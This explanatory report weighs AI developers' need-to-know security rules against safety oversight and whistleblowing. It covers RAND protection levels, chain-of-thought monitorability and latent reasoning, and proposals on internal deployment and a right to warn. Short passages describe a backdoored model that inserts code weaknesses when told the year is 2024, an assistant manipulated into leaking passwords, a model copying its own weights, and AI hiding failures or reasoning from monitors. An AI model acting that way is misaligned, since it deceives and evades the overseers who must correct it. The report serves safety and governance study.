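# Need-to-know rules at AI developers and their effect on safety oversight and whistleblowing

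## What developers restrict, and who needs to see it to judge risk

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep much of what they know about those models secret from the public and often from their own staff. They do this to prevent theft by spies and criminals and leaks to competitors. But some of the same information is evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whether it deceives its testers and whether the company's safeguards work. Security rules can therefore withhold evidence from the people who have to judge the risk. This conflict drew wide attention in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, a reason the three dispute, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

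In security, need to know is the rule that people see information only if their task requires it, however senior or trusted they are. Least privilege applies the same idea to access rights. Each person, program or AI agent gets only the rights its task requires, so an engineer who maintains the billing system cannot open the files that hold a model. Compartmentalization means dividing an organization's information into parts, each open only to a named group, so that nobody has to decide document by document who may see what. An insider-threat program consists of the rules, monitoring and investigations an organization uses to detect staff who steal, leak or sabotage. In January 2024, OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator" whose duties included "analyzing anomalous activities", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*.

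### What developers restrict

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A thief could also remove the safeguards by training the copy further, and nobody could recall the stolen copy.

Model architecture is the design of a model, including how it carries information from one step of computation to the next. Developers restrict access to it and to their training methods, which include the data, the amount of computing power and the procedures. The most obvious harm from a leak is commercial, because a competitor could copy what took the developer years to work out. Developers also guard unreleased models, both because rivals could learn from their test scores how advanced the developer is and because an early version may lack the safeguards that the developer adds before release.

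Incident logs record what a model or an AI agent did when something went wrong. They may contain customers' data, working passwords and a step-by-step account of a successful attack. Security findings describe weaknesses in a developer's defences or in its monitoring of its own models, and attackers could use these descriptions until someone fixes the weaknesses. A fix removes most of that risk, so a delay of a few weeks may be enough to make a security finding safe to publish, whereas a similar delay would not make it safe to publish model weights.

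Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding such information. Some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about compute and training. The commercial reason justifies keeping information from fewer people, because a fact that would help a competitor does little damage if shared with someone who will never compete or pass it on, while many people could do harm with a fact that would help an attacker.

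### Who has to judge the risk

Inside a company, safety teams test models and their safeguards, and committees use the results to advise on what to train or release. A board oversees them. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed addressed an open letter to the company's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. External oversight comes from regulators and independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier AI models. Some evaluators are now embedded, which means they work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. A whistleblower may come from any of these groups.

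There is no agreed list of what each overseer should see. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there are no standards yet even for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report. A reasonable way to determine what each overseer should see is to start from the decision they have to make.

| Overseer | Decision | Information the decision calls for |
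|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Are the model and its safeguards sound enough to go on? | The model before release, its raw reasoning, changes to architecture and training, incident logs |
| Internal safety committee | Should the company release, delay or add safeguards? | The safety team's full results, security findings, dissenting opinions |
| Board | Should it overrule or replace management? | Unredacted conclusions, serious incidents, disagreements among staff |
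| Outside evaluator | Is the developer's own account of the risk correct? | The evidence behind that account, and staff who can answer questions |
| Regulator | Has the developer obeyed the law, and is intervention necessary? | Incident reports, and enough internal records to check them |
| Whistleblower | Is this serious enough to report, and to whom? | Enough of the surrounding facts to rule out an innocent explanation |

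Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, in which the outside evaluator METR assessed one part of the report. That evidence included Anthropic's internal evaluations of AI research ability and its internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. For its assessment, METR had, among other material, a draft of an internal review of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reader with only the published report could have checked whether its reasoning was consistent, but could hardly have checked whether its claims were true.

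None of these decisions requires a personal copy of the weights, although a safety team has to run the model and may have to examine its inner workings. Overseers and security staff therefore disagree mainly about access to architecture, unreleased models, logs and internal results, rather than about the weights, which would do the most harm if stolen.

Whistleblowers are unusual because nobody gives them access to information for that role, so they can report only what they have already seen in their ordinary work. When a company decides which employees can see which information, it also determines, intentionally or not, which dangers each employee could recognize.

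### Reading, copying and telling

In much of the dispute, people conflate three permissions that a company can grant separately: the right to read information where it is kept, the right to copy it and take the copy away, and the right to tell somebody else the information or conclusions drawn from it.

In a review at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, outside researchers could see much more than they could tell the public. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information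 from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

Developers have a reason to limit copying even when they trust the evaluator, because every copy is one more thing that can be stolen. Evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

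What people may disclose also depends on who receives it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes one such arrangement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They may not publish results about it, but the complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority to act on them.

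When permission to read is separate from permission to publish, the fear that an evaluator will publish a secret is a reason to restrict publication, but not enough by itself to ban reading. Similarly, a heavily redacted public report does not prove that its authors saw too little. It may mean only that the public has to take more on trust. Separating the permissions does not remove every risk, because evaluators' staff can remember what they read. AI companies worry that these staff could carry proprietary information to rivals, as The Straits Times also noted, and no control over devices prevents that.

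### A worked example: architecture

An overseer may have to decide whether people can still follow a new model's reasoning. Current reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how far people can detect what a model is doing by reading those steps. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

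How much a model's written reasoning can be trusted depends partly on whether the model has to write it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model needing to think out loud and merely tending to. The need comes from the architecture. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which pass computation up through a stack of layers and then produce a token, a word or piece of a word. Information moves only upward within the stack, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token back in at the bottom.

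Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can perform one step, and a problem takes 1,000 steps, each dependent on the one before. One pass through the layers covers 100 steps, so the model needs ten passes and has to write out its intermediate work nine times between them. A monitor can read that text each time. If the last layer's output, a long list of numbers, instead returns directly to the first layer, the model can run all 1,000 steps without writing a word. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues warned that such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts".

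The altered model might still print a tidy chain of thought. An overseer with nothing but transcripts could then find two models equally readable, although one of them had to write its reasoning down and the other did not. (Even the necessity guarantees less than one would like. Some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but the incriminating part might not, and a model could in principle use words in a private sense.)

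An overseer who doesn't know a model's architecture can still learn something about how well its reasoning can be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores written reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Both scores require only the text. The paper offers them as a complement to stress tests against deliberately evasive models, and a complete written argument may not be the one the model used. An overseer can also test how hard a problem the model can solve without writing out its reasoning. This ability is one of two indirect measures in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which found that some architectural changes improve it. An outside test can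 therefore detect an effect of such changes. But a reassuring result covers only the problems tested, and knowing the design would help the overseer judge how much reassurance to take from it.

If the readable text does disappear, the overseer will probably need more access than before. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes how researchers detected misaligned reasoning in a latent-reasoning model by examining its internal states, even where the output looked harmless. Other methods partly translate such states back into words. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which transcripts do not provide.

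The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the safety document released with the model, reported lower monitorability than in earlier models on OpenAI's standard tests, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The news site The Information had claimed that a new technique made Astra more powerful while revealing less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called that reporting "confused", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story. Outsiders therefore knew that measured monitorability had declined, but the cause was disputed. The cause matters because a decline that comes from the model's design calls for a different remedy from one that comes from training.

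The case for secrecy is also stronger for architecture than for most things an evaluator might ask to see. The same story describes OpenAI's model designs as among its most closely guarded secrets. A design idea may fit into a sentence, so anyone who reads it effectively has a copy, and only a promise keeps them from sharing it. There is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Pachocki also raised concerns about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor, and publishing the design of such a model could plausibly contribute to one.

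METR's staff at Anthropic have access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, but model architecture has so far been off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged material, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cites the risk of a leak, but aims to share architectural information, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it.

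Overseers might often be able to judge risk without seeing the whole design. A developer could state whether any path in the model carries information from late layers back to early ones without passing through text, and for how many steps, without revealing the rest. The overseer would then have to trust the statement or find someone allowed to check it. Developers sometimes disclose part of a secret for safety reasons. OpenAI published its internal perplexity figures for models from GPT-3.5 onward, which measure how well a model predicts the next token. Pachocki conceded that this helps competitors but considered the need for shared safety measures more urgent, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The figures are also safety evidence because OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything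 down.

### Three views of where the line should run

Supporters of strict need-to-know would share each secret only with people whose work depends on it, and would apply the same rule to overseers. They argue that every additional reader makes theft or a leak more likely. Critics respond that the rule hides dangers from the people best placed to notice them and gives management an easy reason to dismiss those who object. They want information that bears on risk to circulate unless the company can show why it must not. Advocates of controlled access would let named overseers read nearly everything, including trade secrets, but would restrict what they may copy and whom they may tell.

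## The case for strict need-to-know

A frontier AI model is expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, gives a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens for running a model of that kind. A thief who gets the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Supporters of strict need-to-know conclude that capable attackers will keep trying to steal weights, and that developers should limit access so that attackers have as few people as possible to bribe, deceive or threaten.

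Much current practice draws on that report. Since 2025, for example, Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels of protection to describe the security goals in its Frontier Safety Framework.

### Why insiders worry security specialists

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting outdated software to an armed break-in. One of the list's nine categories, human intelligence, covers attacks that work through people. A spy can bribe or blackmail an employee, train a candidate to apply for a sensitive job, or use an investment to gain leverage over the company. Insiders can also make many of the other attacks easier, sometimes through carelessness. The experts disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

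A spy doesn't have to admit to being one. RAND points out that an attacker can choose a false identity to suit the target's beliefs. An employee who thinks the company should be more open might be approached by a supposed campaigner for transparency, and one who wants AI to advance more slowly by a supposed ally. Such an employee could hand over secrets as a matter of conscience. This is probably the best reason for not letting well-meaning staff decide for themselves what to share, because good intentions don't tell them who is really on the other end. (It also gives a security team a professional reason to be wary of the employees most likely to blow a whistle.)

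RAND's 2024 report listed steps developers could take right away, including cutting the number of people authorized to access the weights, starting an insider-threat program and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks. It also told developers to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. Many other controls depend on this, since developers can't log access to copies they don't know exist. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said some developers' weights were still on researchers' laptops.

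Some of RAND's experts insisted that model weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND would ease this conflict by letting people use a model through software that runs their experiments without giving them the weights.

### From weights to know-how

The 2024 report left model architecture outside its scope, partly because a design is easy to carry away and many more people need to know it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed earlier that year, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that developers had to protect such secrets anyway.

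He attributed progress in AI to more computing power and better algorithms, each contributing about a threefold gain per year. A rival state that stole the algorithms would therefore gain as much as if it had built a far larger computing cluster. He considered these secrets more important than the weights at the time, because the weights of a 2024 model would soon be obsolete, while the methods researchers were then discovering could carry over into every later model. Weights would become decisive once a model could do AI research itself, because a thief could then run many copies and catch up quickly.

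Aschenbrenner also argued that this matters for safety, because a developer with a comfortable lead can slow down to solve a safety problem, while one whose rival is a few weeks behind probably can't. He accepted that people carry algorithmic secrets in their heads, but thought that perhaps only dozens needed the key details of any one breakthrough, few enough for a company to vet, separate and closely monitor. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their strategies secret even though an employee could explain the essentials to a competitor in an hour.

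RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives figures close to Aschenbrenner's. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a year of progress was equivalent to having about 2.8 times as much computing power, and two years to having about eight times as much.

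A single stolen secret is worth much less than that, because the figures describe the progress of a whole field, much of which researchers published openly. A stolen method, unlike stolen weights, does not give the thief a working model. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, the thief also needs chips, data and engineers to use the method, and someone else may soon discover it independently.

The 2026 report supplements the 2024 one. It keeps the five levels for weights and adds five parallel levels for "algorithmic insights", its term for the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Its central principle is compartmentalization, which OpenAI reportedly practises and calls "information tenting". Each level in the table adds to the protections of the one before, and the table lists only some of the measures.

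| Level | Attacker it should stop | For weights (2024) | Added for know-how (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Least privilege, access logs | Test models kept off the public internet |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies | Research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Approval by several people, copy-resistant software, an insider-threat program | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour |
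| 4 | A state operation with 100 specialists, a year and $10 million | Hardware limits on outbound data, integrity tests of staff | Two-person access, traceable copies, travel restrictions |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation with 1,000 specialists, years and $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network | No remote work, nobody in more than one top compartment |

RAND considered level 5 unachievable in 2024. It described its lists as a starting point for security teams, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights should be secret. Supporters of strict secrecy can therefore use RAND's work to show how to protect a fact from a given attacker, but they need a separate argument that the fact should be secret. The harms that RAND's experts debated were mainly to productivity, collaboration and company culture. One of the 20 participants in the 2026 study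 had expertise in AI safety.

### How the measures work

With two-person approval, a spy must recruit or deceive two people instead of one. For example, an engineer who needs to change the system that stores an unreleased model files a request naming the task, and a colleague approves or refuses it. If he approves, she gets access for that task only. The access expires after a set time, and the system keeps a record for review.

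Developers can also enforce such a rule mathematically. Threshold cryptography divides a key among several people so that, say, any two of them can use it together but nobody can use it alone. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person holds one other point on the line. Countless lines pass through a single point, so one person cannot work out the key. Two points determine the line, and therefore the key. (Real systems use arithmetic over a finite set of numbers, so that one point reveals nothing at all.)

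Limits on outbound data make model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to copy out, which gives the security team time to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced early limits of this kind, along with two-person authorization for access to weights. Some of RAND's experts thought limits on outbound data were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

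Such limits don't protect a design idea that fits into a kilobyte and could be sent out in a thousandth of a second. Developers protect written know-how with data-loss prevention software, which recognizes sensitive files and blocks attempts to move them. In the stricter version that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, the operating system labels a sensitive file and applies the same label to every copy or extract. It then blocks any transfer of labeled data to a memory stick or an unapproved program.

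Logging records who opened what and when. Monitoring software uses those records to establish each person's usual behaviour and raises an alert when it changes, for instance when somebody suddenly downloads many files from a project they have never worked on. At level 4, a security team would also compare building-entry records, travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications. An alert can justify a closer look but is weak evidence of guilt, because most alerts will concern innocent people. If a company has 3,000 employees and one thief, a system that wrongly flags 1% of staff each month will flag about 30 innocent people a month, even if it also flags the thief.

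Vetting ranges from a commercial background check at level 3 to government-style clearance at level 5. It is meant to keep spies out, but it can fail badly. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for well over a decade from inside the US intelligence community, where vetting is much stricter than at a technology company. Supporters of strict need-to-know see such failures as a reason to add compartments, because a spy who passes every check still reaches only one part of the company's secrets.

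When information leaks, investigators can try to trace it by comparing the leaked material with access logs. A company can also set a canary trap beforehand by giving each reader a slightly different version of a document. Ten small changes, each present or absent, produce 1,024 distinct versions. If one appears outside the company, the pattern of changes shows whose copy it was. It doesn't show the motive for the leak or whether that person was responsible, because someone else may have taken the copy.

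### What has been stolen

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the clearest example of an insider who stole AI secrets. US prosecutors first charged him in 2024 and expanded the charges in 2025, and a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. According to the indictment, he copied material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The secrets concerned the chips and computing systems Google uses to train its models. The case supports the claim that an ordinary employee can evade the monitoring of a rich and experienced company. It is weaker evidence for need-to-know rules, which would have stopped him only from taking material his job did not require.

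The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but had not reached the systems where it builds and keeps its models. Compartments are meant to limit such losses, because when staff discuss their work in a place open to much of the company, one break-in exposes many projects at once. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. That response is in tension with the claim that such secrets are a matter of national security.

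Model weights have also leaked. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were circulating online. Mistral, a French developer, confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both leaks happened after the developer shared the weights with outsiders it trusted, as supporters of strict need-to-know would predict. But the harm appears to have been modest, and Meta soon released a more capable successor for anyone to download.

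Other accusations are harder to assess. According to Fortune, Apple's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI includes claims of stolen laptops, secret moles and recruitment as espionage. The claims come from one party in a commercial dispute, and in this case an AI developer is the alleged thief.

Public cases probably understate the threat. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is plausible because victims of successful spying usually don't know it happened. But outsiders therefore have to take much of the case for the strictest measures on trust, and people whose job is to prevent such attacks may overestimate the threat.

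### Theft and imitation

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from inside the company. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions through the public service and trains its own model on the answers. The new model imitates the original's behaviour, but its weights are different and it may lack abilities that the questions did not draw out.

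Need-to-know rules barely affect a competitor's ability to imitate a model by querying it, since this takes no employee's help, password or internal document. Successful imitation is therefore poor evidence that too many employees knew a secret. To make imitation harder, a developer can limit how many questions one account may ask, look for suspicious patterns and reveal less in each answer. Hiding the model's raw reasoning from customers also helps, but that is no reason to hide it from the company's own safety staff.

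### Why supporters count secrecy as safety

A developer's safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. The developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close abusers' accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy, and a thief can also remove the safeguards built into the model. If a model could help someone build a weapon, every other precaution depends on preventing theft of the weights.

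The same limits restrain AI agents, which increasingly work inside the companies that build them. An agent with broad access could leak secrets by accident or because someone has tampered with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers manipulated GitHub's coding assistant into revealing code and passwords from private projects. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which models wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 but inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. If training cannot guarantee that an agent is trustworthy, it makes sense to limit what the agent can access. Two-person approval and slow outbound connections would hinder a model that tried to copy its own weights, just as they would a human thief.

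Critics object that secrecy mainly protects profits. Supporters reply that a secret can be both commercially valuable and dangerous. They add that a company interested only in profit would spend too little on security, because it would try to prevent its own losses but ignore most of the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else. Aschenbrenner complained that AI companies protected their secrets too weakly, and the strictest measures, such as a ban on remote work, would slow a company down in a competitive market.

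This reply is convincing for weights and for knowledge that would help someone cause mass harm, but less so for general improvements in efficiency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it highly contested whether the spread of such improvements is good or bad for society. Aschenbrenner's answer also depends on the belief that the leading developer would use its lead to make its models safer.

Even where secrecy is justified, its benefit depends on whom a company excludes. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 63% with 1,000 people and about 4.9% with 50, which is a strong argument for cutting a long access list. Adding five overseers to those 50 raises the chance only to about 5.4%. Supporters of strict need-to-know can answer that outsiders may be easier targets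 than employees, and that for a sufficiently dangerous secret even half a percentage point of added risk is too much.

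## The case that need-to-know hides danger

Keeping an employee out of a project reduces the risk of a leak, but it also removes someone who might have noticed that something was wrong. Critics of strict need-to-know rules think companies overlook this second effect. They worry most about AI capable enough to do a company's own research, because it could become dangerous before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

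### Training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to lead a forecasting nonprofit, made this argument in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance somebody would train it before the end of the decade.

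He guessed that companies at the time typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected leaders to hide AGI for longer, because they would fear that there would be a public backlash, rivals would race harder and opponents might stop the project. Only company leaders, security staff and a few teams would know what the latest systems could do. AI would also make the secret easier to keep, since a project that automates its own research needs fewer people.

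Within that circle, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the AI was aligned, meaning it had the goals and limits its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to act on. One of Kokotajlo's examples is a proposal to redesign and retrain a system so that people can monitor its high-level thoughts. The proposal would be judged by the people whose project it would delay, and the work would take time and money and produce a less powerful system, with no certainty of success.

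Kokotajlo distinguished AI failures that people are free to discover from failures that the AI tries to stop people from noticing and fixing. Developers can make many mistakes of the first kind and correct them, but a single hidden failure could be catastrophic if the system is very capable and has broad permissions. He expected hurried development to produce at least a few of these hidden failures, and concluded that the most likely result was superhuman AI that the people in charge wrongly believed to be aligned.

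He didn't expect the White House to correct the error. A president who already knew about the project would probably see a whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also lack the expertise to evaluate the company's safety claims and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because each one might leak.

Kokotajlo had once opposed openness because he thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he believed that rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless, and that the Chinese government would find out about the milestones anyway. He pointed out that Manhattan Project officials kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union.

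Kokotajlo still wanted to keep the weights from terrorists, but he proposed making public what the systems could do and how companies judged their safety. Once its models passed some threshold, a company would publish its best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticize that document publicly without prior approval. He estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

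Kokotajlo accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he was less confident in these proposals than in the argument behind them. His claim that rivals would find out anyway is most plausible for a state with a large spy service, and less so for another American company. Such a company may learn from a published score that some approach has worked and put more money into finding it. But it couldn't learn from the score how to build the model, and Kokotajlo's proposals do not require a developer to publish its training methods.

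### Models that never leave the company

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it (*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*, 2025). In an earlier paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo expects companies to use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else can, and notes that companies may limit access to chosen teams or leaders.

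The paper's two main concerns are loss of control and hidden concentrations of power. Secrecy could contribute to a loss of control if a model with an undetected fault helps write the training code for its successor, which may inherit the fault and then help build the next model. Customers, journalists and academic researchers find many of the faults in public models, but they would see none of these versions until the company released one.

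Testing before public release doesn't solve this problem. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that such testing suits products like cars and toys, where the main risk is to the consumer. A dangerous AI model can do harm before release, because a spy can steal it, an insider can misuse it, or the model can act against its developers' wishes.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* nevertheless recommends need-to-know limits on who may use internal models. Under its proposal, cleared staff and the government would stay informed, but the public would be told little. Apollo and Kokotajlo agree that too few people would know about the most capable systems, but disagree about how many more should. A reader can accept Apollo's account of the danger without supporting Kokotajlo's proposal to let thousands of outsiders use unreleased models.

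### Exclusive access as a route to power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, considers what a small group could deliberately do with such a system. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and other staff, who can refuse. If AI can do their work, a leader no longer needs their consent.

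The report describes three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, including military ones. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Strict secrecy matters most for exclusive access, because it prevents rivals and officials from preparing for the AI's abilities and colleagues from objecting to how it is used.

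Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against such uses, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent institutions so that each can check the others. They also recommend strong information security, because an intruder or a dishonest employee could tamper with a model to give it a secret loyalty. In their view, a developer needs both secure systems and people outside its leadership who know what those systems can do.

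### The "Right to Warn" letter

If nobody outside a company knows about a danger, only insiders can warn of it. This was a premise of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024. According to TIME, it had thirteen signatories, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Six remained anonymous, and Kokotajlo was among those who gave their names.

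The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Until governments oversaw the companies effectively, they wrote, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them accountable. But confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be ignoring those concerns. In the letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, the signatories added that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

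They made four requests of AI companies, parts of which later statutes and company policies answer:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding financial benefits that people have already earned.
2. Provide an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. (DailyAI's *Former OpenAI employees publish ‘Right to Warn’ open letter* (2024) includes this request in its summary.)
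3. Support "a culture of open criticism", in the words that Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes, and let staff speak to the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

These requests are limited. The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. The exception for trade secrets leaves a difficult case unresolved, because a company could apply it to a design that makes a model harder to monitor.

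Some readers complained that the letter lacked substance. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories accused the company of recklessness but offered few details. A commentary from CASMI, a machine-safety centre at Northwestern University, called it baffling that the signatories focused on agreements they had signed rather than on the dangers. People bound by confidentiality agreements would be likely to give few details, but so would people with nothing alarming to report, so the lack of detail is weak evidence either way.

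The letter covers only what employees may say about things they already know. A company could grant all four requests and still hear no warning about a project if nobody with access to it recognized the danger.

### Fewer people to spot an error

Critics claim that a smaller group will miss more errors, that companies tend to admit people who agree with them, and that secrecy gives those people power over everyone else. These three claims need separate testing.

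The claim about errors is plausible, but it depends on more than the number of readers. Kokotajlo recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. This small, secret group did the calculations, argued about them and correctly concluded that the test was safe. But he argues that the physicists could calculate from known laws, whereas AI developers have no comparable laws to predict what goals a model will acquire in training. Having several experts who think differently is more useful when they must rely on judgment than when they can calculate the answer.

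Giving a few well-placed people access can also make a large difference. METR and Redwood Research each sent only one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring in 2026, and they found flaws in it. This supports giving access to people with the skill and independence to check a company's work, but it is weak evidence about whether giving access to hundreds more employees would help.

Compartments also divide the evidence. Suppose one team notices that a model behaves better when it seems to recognize a test, while another sees unexplained attempts to reach the internet. Each team may have an innocent explanation for what it saw, and only somebody who knows both facts would be alarmed. Hiring more people into either compartment wouldn't help. The strictest version of RAND's scheme, in which nobody belongs to more than one top compartment, would make the two facts especially hard to connect unless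 some overseer were exempt.

### Selection for agreement

Kokotajlo calls the likely decision-makers a "tiny group of biased people" and suspects they would be motivated to believe they had not taken huge risks. This bias could affect anyone responsible for a project, however the company chose them. Selecting people for agreement would make the bias worse, because those best able to resist it would never join or would soon leave.

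Need-to-know rules base access on whether a person's task requires the information, not on whether the person agrees with the company. But managers assign the tasks, and a manager who finds a critic tiresome can give the work to somebody else without breaking any security rule. Managers may also sincerely believe that critics are more likely to leak.

Kokotajlo offers no evidence about how companies choose whom to admit, so it is reasonable to suspect, but not established, that they select for agreement. A company could check by comparing how often admitted and excluded staff had objected to earlier decisions. It could also let an independent board or committee choose some of the people on each access list.

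### Power in the hands of those who know

Knowing about a model gives someone less power than being able to use it. If 1,000 employees know that a model can plan cyberattacks but only the chief executive can use it without supervision, their knowledge limits the executive only if they can detect misuse and act on it. A rule that two people must approve each sensitive use would restrain the executive even if hardly anyone else knew about the model.

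Some security rules reduce concentrated power. The danger is greatest when the rules bind ordinary staff but exempt the leaders, or when the leaders control the only record of who used the model and for what. No group has yet seized a country through exclusive access to AI, so this part of the case rests on reasoning about how past leaders depended on other people. That reasoning still supports letting someone outside the leadership see the records of how a company uses its best models.

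### How many people should know?

An example with invented numbers shows how the benefits and risks of admitting more people to a project can differ. Suppose each person has a 0.2% chance of leaking the project's secrets in a given year and a 5% chance of noticing and reporting a hidden problem. If 20 people act independently, the chance that none of them reports the problem is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one report is about 64%.

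| People admitted | Chance of at least one leak | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 64% |
| 100 | 18% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 86% | Nearly 100% |

Increasing the number of people who know from 20 to 100 raises the risk of a leak by about 14 percentage points and the chance of a report by 35. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises the risk of a leak by another 68 points and the chance of a report by less than one. On these numbers, 20 people are too few to detect problems reliably, but telling everyone improves detection very little over telling 100.

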